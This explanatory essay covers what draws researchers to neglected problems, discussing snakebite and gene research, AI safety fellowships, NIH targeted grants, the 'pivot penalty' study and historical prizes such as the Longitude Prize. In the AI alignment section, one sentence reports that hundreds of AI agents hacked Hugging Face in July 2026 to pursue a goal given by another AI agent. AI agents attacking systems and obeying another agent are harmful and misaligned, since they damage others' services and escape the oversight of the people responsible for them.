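# What has turned bystanders into contributors on neglected research problems

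## What is a neglected research problem, and when has a bystander become a contributor?

A neglected research problem is one that far fewer people work on than its importance would justify. Funders and scientists have long tried to draw people to such problems with prizes, published lists of questions, summer courses and the like. Field-building is deliberate work to increase the number and skill of people in a research field. Its effectiveness is hard to judge, because a field can grow for reasons unrelated to its organisers, and the people who answer a call might have joined anyway.

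In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked into the history of several young fields for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and concluded that the "obvious" methods of growing a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, often work. He studied only bioethics in any depth, so "often" is an informed impression, not a measured rate.

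Snakebite is an example of a neglected research problem. The World Health Organization's strategy, *Snakebite envenoming*, reports that snakes bite almost 7,400 people a day and that between 81,000 and 138,000 people die of snakebite every year. Research funding does not track deaths very closely. *Smart Decisions* (2025), Impact Global Health's survey of research spending on neglected diseases, reports that HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria received 80% of disease-specific funding in 2023. Funding for snakebite reached a record that year but was still less than $150 million, out of a total of $4.17 billion. Trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing.

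Neglect also changes with time. Snakebite's record came four years after Wellcome, a British health charity, began a seven-year, £80 million research programme on it, while money for trachoma dwindled to zero over several years. (These figures count money, which is only a rough guide to how many scientists are at work.)

The definition depends on the word "justify", and people will disagree about what a problem's importance justifies. A low number of researchers also doesn't prove that a problem is neglected, because there may be a good reason for it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, points out that some causes receive no money because more money would achieve little.

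Human genes allow a rough check on whether neglect is deserved, because biologists have independent signs of which genes matter. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used two of these signs, whether people tolerate losing the gene's function and whether surveys of the whole genome link it to a disease or other trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show these signs, but received about thirteen times the attention. The difference in importance therefore justifies only part of the difference in attention.

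Habit explains part of the rest. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, compared this to the street light effect, the tendency to search where searching is easiest. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, a 2026 paper, still finds attention highly uneven and traces some of this to biological properties that make certain genes harder to study.

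### From bystander to contributor

A bystander is someone who could work on a neglected problem, now or after some training, but does not. A contributor is someone who has produced work on the problem that others in the field can use.

Susana Vázquez Torres went from bystander to contributor as a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Her supervisor, David Baker, runs a laboratory that mainly develops methods for designing new proteins by computer. In January 2025 she and her colleagues published proteins, designed from scratch, that neutralised lethal snake toxins in mice. In Science in Seattle's interview *De Novo Designed Proteins Neutralize Lethal Snake Venom Toxins* (2025), she said she wanted to work on something with an effect in the real world, and that being in such a well-equipped laboratory made her feel responsible for using its tools well. She had other reasons too.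 She comes from Querétaro in Mexico, near the habitats of vipers and rattlesnakes, and hopes to make a career of inventing drugs for neglected diseases, according to UW Medicine's *Deep learning designs proteins against deadly snake venom*. Her team included people who already specialised in snakebite.

She is a contributor because other researchers can build on the proteins. Interest in a problem, a course certificate or a job title would not be enough. Contribution also differs from entry and retention. Entry is a person's first piece of work on a problem, which may come to nothing. Retention means continuing after that first piece of work, or after the first payment. Someone can enter without ever becoming a contributor, and a contributor can leave after one good paper. Judging the usefulness of hundreds of people's work takes a great deal of effort, so most published figures are based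 on a simpler measure, such as whether a graduate of a course now has a job in the field. This is a reasonable stand-in, but it doesn't show whether the person's work was useful.

The path usually runs through six steps:

1. The person hears of the problem.
2. They find a tractable piece of it, one that they could attempt with the skills and equipment they have.
3. They make a first attempt.
4. Somebody who knows the field gives them feedback.
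5. They do more work on the problem.
6. They find a paid position that lets them go on.

People drop out at every one of these stages, and hearing of a problem gets them less far than one might think. The best evidence again comes from genes. A transcriptomic study measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, so the scientists running one inevitably come across obscure genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examined 148 such studies, which together had found 18,295 genes whose activity changed in at least one experiment. When the scientists wrote up their results, they mentioned only 161 of these genes in their titles and abstracts, and those 161 were on the whole much better known than the rest.

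Richardson and colleagues also found that, across biomedicine, papers on less-studied genes tend to collect more citations, so fear of being ignored would not have been a good reason to pass over them. In these large-scale studies, featuring such genes seems neither to help nor to hurt researchers. Genes were more likely to appear in a title or abstract if a ready-made plasmid was available, a ring of DNA that lets a laboratory start work on the gene straight away. That would fit the idea that people stall at the second step because they lack something to start working with. But laboratories also make plasmids for the genes they already study, so the tools may exist because the genes are popular.

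The evidence for the later steps is thinner. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, follows newcomers into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It describes people who watch a video about the subject and never learn where to go next, applicants who give up after a selective programme rejects them, and "fellowship hopping", in which people move between temporary positions without settling into a job. The author acknowledges that some of these "leaks" are guesses.

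Not everyone takes the steps in order. One reader who commented on the post, a mid-career grantmaker, had known vaguely about AI safety for years and became serious about it after seeing a well-paid job advertised on LinkedIn. The employer turned the reader down, but a former classmate who worked there sent some links, and the reader then completed a first course. The prospect of a paid job came before the other steps, and the classmate's message probably mattered as much as the advertisement.

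### Five ways of moving people along

Five mechanisms account for most deliberate attempts to bring people into neglected problems.

Prizes are either inducement prizes, announced in advance for solving a stated problem, or recognition prizes, given for work already done. An inducement prize costs the sponsor little if nobody succeeds, but those who try and fail bear their own costs.

A research agenda makes the case for the few large questions a field should pursue. A recent example is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. It sorts the field's work into four broad areas, from assessing risks before release to preparing society for failures.

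An open problem list is a collection of separate, specific unsolved questions that a reader can pick from. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, wrote one for mathematicians, arranged by branch of mathematics so that readers can turn straight to their own. One of his problems is to find how long the proofs must be when two programs will cooperate only if each can prove that the other will. He suggests that, before attempting any theory, a newcomer could write a small proof-searching program for two such agents and tabulate the proof length at which cooperation appears, which a person could start on this week. The line between research agendas and lists is not sharp. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has the title of a list, but much of the review is about which directions the field should put first.

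Summer courses and fellowships teach outsiders a field's methods over weeks or months, usually alongside people who already work in it. Shared benchmarks are public tasks with fixed data and an agreed score, so even someone who knows nobody in the field can test whether an idea beats the existing ones.

Each mechanism affects only some of the six steps. A prize can spread word of a problem without giving anybody feedback, while a fellowship gives plenty of feedback, but only to people who have heard of the problem and been accepted. No mechanism necessarily lowers the switching cost, which is the time, money and reputation a researcher gives up by moving to a new topic. The only way to tell which steps a mechanism affects in practice is to look at its record.

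### AI alignment and interpretability

Much of the recent evidence comes from two connected fields. The first, AI alignment, is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because a modern system learns whatever scores well on the measure of success used in training, rather than following rules its developers wrote out. Levine gives the example of a service that recommends videos or articles. Its makers intend it to benefit people but measure how long they stay, and material that leaves a user angry or anxious can score very well on that measure.

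The gap matters more once systems act on their own. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents began hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to pursue a goal that another AI agent, not a human, had given them. Levine also describes this incident. Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse of AI by people.

Interpretability is research on how AI models work internally. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer their computations. Sharkey and colleagues break this into taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Even the first step is difficult, because artificial neurons, the obvious parts to separate, often respond to several unrelated things. When researchers examined a small model that had learned clock-style addition (where 9 plus 5 makes 2), they found that it used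 Fourier transforms, a mathematical technique for breaking signals into waves, instead of carrying as a person would.

Interpretability is relevant to alignment because a developer who could read a model's workings would not have to judge its aims from its behaviour alone. But some people study interpretability out of scientific curiosity, so not every newcomer to it is a newcomer to alignment.

The two fields are useful test cases because they are young and were, until recently, small enough for a single programme to make a visible difference. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published material on hiring, still calls AI safety young and small, though it expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in the field in 2026. Unusually, the fields' organisers have also published data on whom they recruited and what became of them. MATS, a programme that pairs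 newcomers with experienced researchers, published a survey of its former participants as the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on a dataset of about 600 people from several programmes. These sources need some care because the organisers have a stake in the results and the dataset includes only fellows who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. By its author's estimate, these are between a third and a half of all fellows.

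### How much can a programme take credit for?

Open Philanthropy and Wellcome were among the funders of the work on snake toxins. Vázquez Torres might have taken up snakebite without their funding, given where she grew up and what she hoped to do with her career. A funder would like to know the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can determine this for one person, but one can at least try to estimate it for a group.

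A hypothetical course has 100 graduates. Two years later 80 of them work in the field, and the organisers report a success rate of 80%. If 60 of them would have entered the field anyway, by teaching themselves or through another programme, the course added only 20 people. If the course cost $1 million, that is $12,500 for each graduate in the field but $50,000 for each person it added. A funder choosing between this course and a prize needs the $50,000 figure.

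The 60 are hard to count, because nobody observes them separately. An obvious move is to look at applicants whom the course turned away. Say that of 100 such people, 30 now work in the field. The difference between the groups is 50, which looks like a respectable estimate of what the course did. It is far too high. The organisers picked the applicants who seemed most able and most committed, and those people would have done better without any course. The gap of 50 is really two gaps added together:

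80 − 30 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 30)

Only the 20 in the first bracket came from the course. The 30 in the second are a selection effect, meaning they reflect whom the programme admitted rather than what it did for them. An organiser could remove most of this effect by drawing lots among equally good applicants and following up both winners and losers. With enough people in the draw, the losers' results would show roughly what the winners would have done without the course.

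Without a lottery, organisers mostly ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24% of participants said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. These answers are useful, but people are not very good at predicting what they would have done, and they may want to be kind to a programme they enjoyed.

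*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review, draws on a different answer from MATS alumni, 30% of whom said they would have taken part without a stipend. It infers that people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. That may be right about many of them, but someone willing to work unpaid may still lack a mentor, and without one can get stuck at the fourth step.

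Even a correct count of 20 leaves some things out. A course may bring people into the field a year or two sooner, which is worth something even for those who would have come anyway. But if the field has a fixed number of jobs, some of the 20 may have taken positions that other able people would have filled, in which case the field has gained fewer than 20 researchers. It also matters what the 20 gave up. A biologist who leaves trachoma for snakebite takes effort away from another neglected problem.

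## How much does it take to move an established scientist to a new problem?

An established scientist who changes topic leaves a lot behind. Biomedical laboratories routinely spend more than $100,000 on a single instrument, and their heads have usually spent years building skills and a reputation that suit the old subject. A funder can try to make up for this by reserving money for people who work on a neglected problem. Economists have estimated how much money this takes and studied how well scientists' work does after they move.

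### The price of a small move

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, runs open competitions in which scientists choose their own subjects. It also issues requests for applications, which are calls for proposals on a stated subject with money reserved for the winners. According to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, a typical grant of this kind provides $2–3 million over four years.

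Many of these calls are meant to draw scientists to neglected problems. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they write them to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Congress also has some influence, because its members ask for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patients' groups. But a call rarely covers just one disease. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, NIH asked for a Zika vaccine as part of a call for countermeasures against a range of pathogens.

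In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used these calls to estimate how far scientists will shift their work for money. The calls differed in how much they offered and in how far their topics were from each scientist's past research. He used data on who applied to which calls to work out how much extra money made up for a given amount of extra distance.

To measure distance, Myers borrowed the method that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, uses to suggest related articles. It scores the similarity of two texts, a and b, by adding up their shared topics:

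Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here f(j) is how common topic j is across all documents, and λ(j, x) depends on how often the topic comes up in text x. Two texts therefore score highly if they both often mention something rare, such as one obscure virus, while a shared mention of "patients" adds very little. Myers compared the objectives of each call with each scientist's earlier publications. The score measures shared vocabulary, so a scientist with exactly the right methods will score low if they have always written about something else.

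Myers then had more than 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. When similarity rose by one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between one case and the average), the chance of applying rose by about 16 in 10,000. It rose by only 2.4 in 10,000 when the money rose by one standard deviation.

That comparison slightly understates the effect of money, because a larger sum also attracts more rivals, and scientists know this when they decide. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist should expect, based on how close other scientists' work was to the call. Accounting for this raised the effect of money to 4.1 in 10,000 and the effect of similarity to 17.5 in 10,000, which is still about four times as large.

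The effect of similarity is also heavily concentrated among the scientists whose work is closest to a call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the article, says that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Even scientists who are closer to a call than 80% of their colleagues are very unlikely to respond to it.

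Myers's best-known estimate is that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. It comes from the abstract of the 2018 working paper, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced. The published article's abstract gives neither number, only "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The article's online appendix repeats the fourfold figure, so the multiple is safer to quote than the dollar amount.

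The appendix illustrates how small this move is with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Judging by what NIH applicants usually do, an average next project would be about as different as a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), a relative of HIV, in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to the scientist's current work would be a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would want four times the expected funding to choose the SIV project over the dengue one. Getting vaccine researchers to work on snakebite would probably require a much longer move, so the estimate is not much of a guide to what it would cost.

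"Expected" funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder does not have to quadruple each grant. More awards or fewer competitors would also raise the expected sum. According to the Council's description of the working paper, one additional competitor deterred scientists about as much as an extra $80,000 attracted them.

Some of the price may have nothing to do with distance. Myers points out that if scientists could change direction for free, they would crowd into whichever competition paid better until the two paid the same, so a lasting difference in pay should mean that entering one of them has an extra cost. Targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same area and period, and about 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. But scientists may also want more money to work on subjects they find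 dull or hopeless, even nearby ones. This is plausible because NIH staff deliberately choose areas that few people are applying to work on. A funder has to pay for the dislike as well as the distance, but if dislike is a large part of the price, looking for people closer to the problem will save less money than it seems.

### Did the money buy anything lasting?

Myers also estimated how much scientists published after winning targeted and open grants. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the applicant, he used each application's distance from the funding cutoff. The working paper concluded that the costs and benefits of the two kinds of grant were about the same. The published article is more favourable to targeted grants, and says they attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

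The gain seems to be in quantity. The Council estimates 16–24% more publications, with no improvement in the standing of the journals. The published appendix also shows no clear difference between targeted and open grants in the journals where winners published.

NIH wants good research for its money, so it benefits when productive scientists apply. But attracting them is less impressive as a way of creating contributors, because this is a selection effect, and those scientists would presumably have been productive on some other subject.

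Retention looks poor. According to the Council, many of the funded researchers went back to their main interests when the grant ended, and Myers thought lasting change would probably take "much larger, sustained levels of investments". This evidence is weaker than the estimate of the price, since the Council was summarising the working paper and the abstract of the published article does not mention researchers going back. The finding is plausible, though, because when a four-year grant runs out, researchers still have their equipment and contacts in their old subject.

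### How the work fares after a move

Scientists who ask for a lot of money to move may be judging their own interests correctly. Hill, Yin and colleagues found in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024) that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less influential their new work tends to be. They call this the pivot penalty. The version that Nature published in 2025 covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents.

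They measured the distance of a move by the journals that researchers cite. For each paper, they compared the mix of journals in its references with the mix in the same author's work over the previous three years:

pivot = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_old‖)

R_new and R_old are lists of how often each journal appears, and the fraction, known as cosine similarity, measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A pivot of 0 means that the mix of journals has not changed, and a pivot of 1 means that the new paper cites none of the old journals. If an author has always cited journals A and B equally, and a new paper cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5. That is an ordinary pivot, since the median in 2020, excluding papers on COVID-19, was 0.60. For patents, which don't cite journals in the same way, the researchers used the official technology codes of the earlier patents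 that each one cited.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits. The rate fell steadily as pivots grew, to 2.2% for the largest. For patents it fell from 8.0% to 3.8%. Hit rates for papers declined with pivot size in 93% of the 154 scientific fields they examined, and in most fields the decline has become steeper over the past five decades.

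Some of this penalty could arise because weaker researchers move around more, so Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with one another. In that comparison, the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to be hits, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap was 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 in the raw figures, so about three-quarters of the penalty remains.

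One explanation for the penalty is reputation: readers in the new field don't know the scientist's name. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person had published in the same journal, for roughly the same readers. The penalty was about 28% less steep, which suggests that reputation matters but is not the main cause. Lack of expertise in the new field may matter more. Papers with large pivots tended to combine knowledge in unusual ways, but they made little use of the combinations already well established in the field.

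Papers by larger teams, and by teams with new co-authors who might know the new field, did better on average, but among these papers, those with larger pivots still did worse.

### COVID-19

The pandemic created extreme demand for work on coronaviruses and pandemics, which few researchers had studied before 2020. By May of that year, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about COVID-19. They came from researchers in every field, including law and education, who had moved a long way, with a median pivot of 0.82. However far the researchers had moved, their COVID-19 papers were less likely than other papers to acknowledge a grant, so many researchers seem to have moved without the kind of targeted money that Myers studied.

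The papers were too new to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published hits. COVID-19 papers appeared in much better journals than other papers, but the penalty for large pivots remained and cancelled most of that advantage. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in less successful journals than papers on other subjects whose authors had moved the median distance or less.

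So urgency got people to take up new problems but did not make up for their lack of preparation. A journal's standing is admittedly a poor guide to a paper's usefulness in an emergency. A modest study of school closures may have helped a government more than an excellent paper on another subject.

### How far to trust the penalty

The same doubt applies to the whole study. Citations measure how much attention other researchers paid to a paper, and a good paper by an unknown newcomer may get less than it deserves. Hill and colleagues partly address this by also looking at people outside the field. In their patents, inventors were 43% less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest. Stock-market investors valued patents with the largest pivots 29% lower than those with the smallest. It is unlikely that academics, inventors and investors would all make the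 same mistake.

However, none of these measures accounts for how important the problem is. If only a handful of people work on a problem, a moderately good paper there may do more good than a hit in a crowded field. The penalty is also for moving far from one's earlier work, not for choosing a neglected problem. Hill and colleagues looked at how far scientists had moved, whereas the gene researchers whose work suggested that papers on less-studied genes collect more citations looked at the papers' topics. A scientist already close to a neglected problem may lose nothing by taking it up.

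Another objection is that people may move when their old research is going badly, so their next work might have been weak on any topic. Comparing researchers with themselves doesn't rule this out. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for unplanned moves. They identified 13,456 retracted papers and followed people who had cited one before its retraction but had not written it. These people then moved 2.5 percentage points further on the pivot scale than similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Both effects were larger (3.7 and 0.7 points) among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once.

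This is better evidence that moving itself causes the damage, but it is not conclusive. When a result turns out to be wrong, scientists who built on it lose part of the basis for their own work, which could weaken their next papers even if they did not move.

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, has also reviewed the study in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The anonymous evaluator praised the data and the method's wide reach, but thought that the paper had not looked hard enough at the benefits of moving. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards, or changes in what journals prefer to publish, might explain some of the results, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

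The paper has evidence on most of these points. Measuring distance by field gave similar results. The penalty has grown for both scientific papers and patents. Changing tastes among journals might explain the growth for papers, but not for patents, since journal editors have no role in granting them.

The timing of rewards is harder to dismiss. Hill and colleagues counted citations over different periods, which made little difference. But their main measure compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who changes field for good soon stops counting as a mover. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the first few papers after a move. A researcher who writes two mediocre papers on a neglected problem and then ten good ones would be a great success for field-building, but would still appear in these figures as an example of the penalty. Hill and colleagues say that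 longer-run shifts need more study, including whether people should persist after a failed pivot.

Nature responded to the study with an editorial arguing that institutions should encourage and reward a willingness to explore new fields, according to Academica's summary, *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Rewards could compensate researchers for lost citations. They would do less about the lack of expertise that seems to cause much of the loss, because expertise takes time or teaching to acquire.

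### Near neighbours and newcomers

If scientists are harder to move the further they are from a problem, the obvious people to recruit are those already close to it. Myers's results suggest that closeness matters a great deal, since even fairly close scientists hardly ever answered the calls. A funder could also pick out a part of the problem that suits skills scientists already have. In the snake toxin work, for example, David Baker's laboratory, where Vázquez Torres was a doctoral student, applied its existing methods for designing proteins to a new target, and snakebite specialists on the team supplied the knowledge that the protein designers lacked. But a neglected problem may have few scientists close to it, and some of them will be working on other neglected problems.

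Hill and colleagues found that the penalty for moving was slightly smaller for younger researchers, but still strong very early in a career. This only weakly supports the expectation that people early in their careers are also easier to move because they have less to give up.

That finding leaves out some of the people recruiters care about most. The pivot measure compares a new paper with an author's earlier ones, so it excludes anyone who has not yet published. Even the young researchers in the data had already begun to specialise. A student choosing a first subject has no old field to leave, and may need a much smaller incentive than someone three years further on.

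The penalty also measures how well the work does, not what it would take to persuade someone to do it. Young researchers probably ask for less money, since they rarely have a laboratory to re-equip. But they take a bigger risk than a professor with a permanent post, because a couple of poorly cited papers could keep them from getting their next job.

Targeted grants do not seem to have appealed especially to newcomers. In Myers's data, new investigators submitted about 20% of applications to targeted calls and 26% of those to open competitions, even though, according to the Council, first-time applicants had a better chance of success in the targeted calls. These are raw percentages, and the two groups of applicants differed in other ways. But a research grant is mainly useful to someone who already has a post and a laboratory, while someone choosing a first subject is more likely to need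 a supervisor.

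## Have prizes brought new people into neglected problems?

Grant funders have to decide in advance who will do good work, and they usually prefer people with a track record. Prize sponsors pay only for results, so they can let people they don't know try. Prizes might therefore reach bystanders whom grants miss, including people without a research post or a laboratory.

Inducement prizes could bring new people into neglected problems in several ways. The money may attract people, though less than the headline sum suggests. If 20 equally good entrants compete for $1 million, each can expect $50,000 on average, minus the cost of trying. People also learn from the announcement that the problem exists, and from the rules what would count as solving it. Examples of inducement prizes include the Clay Millennium Prizes in mathematics, the ARC Prize in AI and some contests in AI alignment.

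Recognition prizes reward finished work and set no target, but they can influence onlookers. When a respected jury honours a topic, a student choosing a subject may conclude that good work there gets noticed. The award could also put people off if they think it means somebody has already done the best work on the topic.

### Ploughs, reapers and medals

The best evidence on inducement prizes comes from farm machinery. Almost every year from 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show in a different part of the country and gave prizes for new machines. It published the list of prizes a year ahead. Its engineers tested the entries rigorously, running reapers on working farms at harvest time and measuring how much force each plough needed.

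In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) used the society's records up to 1939, by which time 15,032 inventions had competed and 1,986 had won awards. They concluded that the prizes had large effects on entry and some effect on patents, and that medals mattered more than money.

Counting entries would not have been enough to show this, because the society offered more and larger prizes where it thought machines most needed improving, and inventors may already have been moving into those areas. Reaper entries might have risen in the year of a big reaper prize even without the prize.

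From 1856 to 1872, however, the society stopped choosing prize categories year by year. It had been receiving more entries than its engineers could test, so it set a three-year cycle: machines for tillage and drainage in one year, for growing and harvesting crops in the next, and for preparing crops and cattle food in the third. Reapers were now eligible every third year, regardless of what their makers were doing. If entries and patents rose in a category's prize years and fell in between, the prizes probably caused the rise, since ideas for reapers are unlikely to follow the same three-year cycle by chance. Brunt and colleagues compared each category with itself over time, allowing for long-run trends and for anything that affected all the categories in a given year.

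The detailed estimates are in their working paper of 2011:

| | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Entrants, 1856–1872 | Patents, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling the prize money | +7% | about +12% | no clear effect | less than +1% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | no clear effect | +12% to 16% |

The effect on patents therefore appears only in the rotation years. Brunt and colleagues trust those years most, because the timetable removes the problem of fashionable categories. Inventors also knew further ahead when their turn would come, which may have helped. In the same period, an extra gold medal was associated with 23% more patents whose owners later paid a £50 fee to keep them in force, which suggests that at least some of the additional patents had value.

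The evidence for medals over money is weaker than it looks. The society offered only 16 gold medals in the century, so the estimates for the rotation years must depend on very few of them. It also tended to offer money alongside a gold medal. When Brunt and colleagues allowed for this, the medal's effect on entrants in the rotation years fell from 144% to about 11%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect stayed large in another version of the calculation, and the effect on patents was more robust. Silver medals made little difference to entrants or patents in those years.

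Large sums do seem to have been unnecessary. Doubling the number of money prizes brought 23% more entrants over the century, while raising their average value did not bring more. The typical prize was worth only about a third of the price of one machine, and makers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover their costs. Makers entered because they could show customers the society's mark of approval. That is a good reason to build a better reaper, but it would do little to draw someone to work on trachoma, because most people with the disease are too poor to be customers.

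### Were the entrants new?

Many of the people who entered machines at shows were established manufacturers rather than newcomers to farm machinery. The best sign of newcomers is that these manufacturers objected to them. In 1855 a group of manufacturers complained that the prizes were "an undue stimulus to competition", and a year later another protested that somebody would always be trying to find an improvement.

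Brunt and colleagues followed individual inventors to check whether the prizes had moved them from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice. Only 95 changed category, and prizes did not predict when they would. People who never entered the contests also took out more patents in the categories with gold medals, perhaps because they learned from the published list where farmers wanted something better.

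These checks cover only movement within agriculture, so they cannot show whether inventors gave up textile machines to work on ploughs. Such a shift would benefit farming without increasing invention as a whole. The fixed timetable also meant that an inventor who knew reapers were due for a prize the next year could hold back a finished design until then, which would raise patents in prize years without any extra invention. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results.

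### Prizes that nobody claimed

The economic historian Zorina Khan has a much lower opinion of prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) studied the Royal Society of Arts, which began offering prizes in London in 1754. Like the agricultural society, it published lists of what it wanted. Between 1754 and 1782 it offered almost 6,000 prizes but paid out only about a third of them. (The society often repeated unclaimed prizes the following year, so this count includes some offers more than once.)

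Most of the offers attracted no one. Nobody tried for the gold medal offered in 1777 for a standard measure of sweetness. An offer of several hundred pounds for growing hemp in the American colonies drew no applications between 1760 and 1766, even after the society improved the terms. In other cases the reward was too small. A prize for ironmaking failed because only the owners of large ironworks could have won it, and a better process was already worth far more to them than the prize.

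The society also refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent, so people with valuable inventions had good reason to stay away. John Morris, a carpenter from Greenwich, turned down 20 guineas for his improved window shutters because he preferred to patent them. Khan found that only 14.8% of a sample of about 2,500 awards from 1754 to 1850 were for things that could have been patented. The medals tended to go to fields that produced fewer patents in later decades. Henry Trueman Wood, one of the society's secretaries, later judged its efforts "quite futile".

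Prizes also did not reliably bring in outsiders. In an earlier survey, *Inventing Prizes*, Khan (2015) reported matching exhibitors at nineteenth-century American industrial fairs, where juries gave out medals, with census records. In 1860 the exhibitors owned, on average, almost twice as much personal property as patent holders. Richer exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. The Royal Society of Arts did better in one respect, awarding more than a tenth of its prizes to women, though mostly for fine art and design.

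Cholera is the most worrying of Khan's examples for anyone who wants to use prizes against neglected diseases, because the prizes drew many first attempts but produced hardly any contributors. In nineteenth-century France, the Bréant prize promised 100,000 francs for a cure or a way to prevent epidemics. Many people sent in ideas, most of them useless or irrelevant, and most of the money was still there well into the twentieth century. The Russian government received 125 treatises on cholera for a prize of 25,000 rubles and found none of them workable.

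### The Longitude Prize

Sponsors of modern prizes often take the Longitude Prize as their model. In 1714 the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's east–west position. John Harrison, a clockmaker with little education, eventually built a clock accurate enough to do it. In the popular story, the large reward attracted a humble genius who beat the astronomers.

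Khan points out that people had been working on the longitude problem for more than a century, and that Spain, Venice and Holland had already offered large sums without success. Nobody officially won the British prize. By her account, Harrison waited 47 years for compensation, which did not come from the Board of Longitude, the committee in charge of the prize.

Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), a magazine essay, also rejects the popular story but gives a different account of the payments. According to the essay, the Board turned down more than a hundred poor proposals over 23 years before it held a formal meeting. It then paid Harrison for three decades from a smaller budget for developing promising ideas. If so, something like a research grant helped him. Khan's own figures fit this account, as they show that the Board spent £53,000 on awards during its existence,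 although nobody officially won the £20,000.

It is hard to say whether the longitude prize drew Harrison to the problem. He seems to have been working on clocks for over a decade before he approached the Board of Longitude. The astronomer Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon's movements made a rival method practical, was born nine years after Parliament announced the prize and submitted his work only after friends repeatedly urged him to.

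Economists who have studied the makers of marine clocks are more positive. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, argue that the prize "spurred entry by key inventors" and that the Board's payments along the way helped them invest in research. In a 2015 version, they reported that the timing of those payments had no systematic influence on entry or patents. These findings could both be true, since the prize might have attracted people at the start without later payments attracting more. But Parliament announced this prize only once, so researchers can't compare years with and without it, the way they can for reapers.

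Other popular examples also look weak. In 1863 a company offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, and the inventor John Wesley Hyatt later made a fortune from celluloid. But others were already working on such materials, and the company never paid the prize. Khan searched the records and found that Louis Daguerre never held a French patent, although some economists cite the French government's purchase of his photography patent as a kind of prize.

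### Can both be right?

Brunt and colleagues think prizes encouraged invention, and Khan thinks they mostly did not. Much of the difference comes from the rules of the societies they studied. A reaper maker could win the agricultural society's medal and also hold a patent, so the medal was an extra reward. At the Royal Society of Arts an inventor had to choose, and those with lucrative inventions chose the patent. Khan herself makes this point about the agricultural study.

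They also measured different things. Brunt and colleagues examined whether a category got more entries and patents when it had a prize, while Khan examined whether prizes went to the inventions that industrialised Britain. A prize can lead to more and better ploughs without contributing to the steam engine. Because Khan's sample consists of awards, it shows what kinds of work won, but not how much work people would have done without prizes.

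The studies also disagree about medals because the two societies awarded them differently. The agricultural society gave gold medals sparingly, often after a hard practical trial, and winners could advertise them. The Royal Society of Arts gave many of its gold medals to people in agriculture, which interested its landowning members, so its medals were a much weaker sign that an invention was important.

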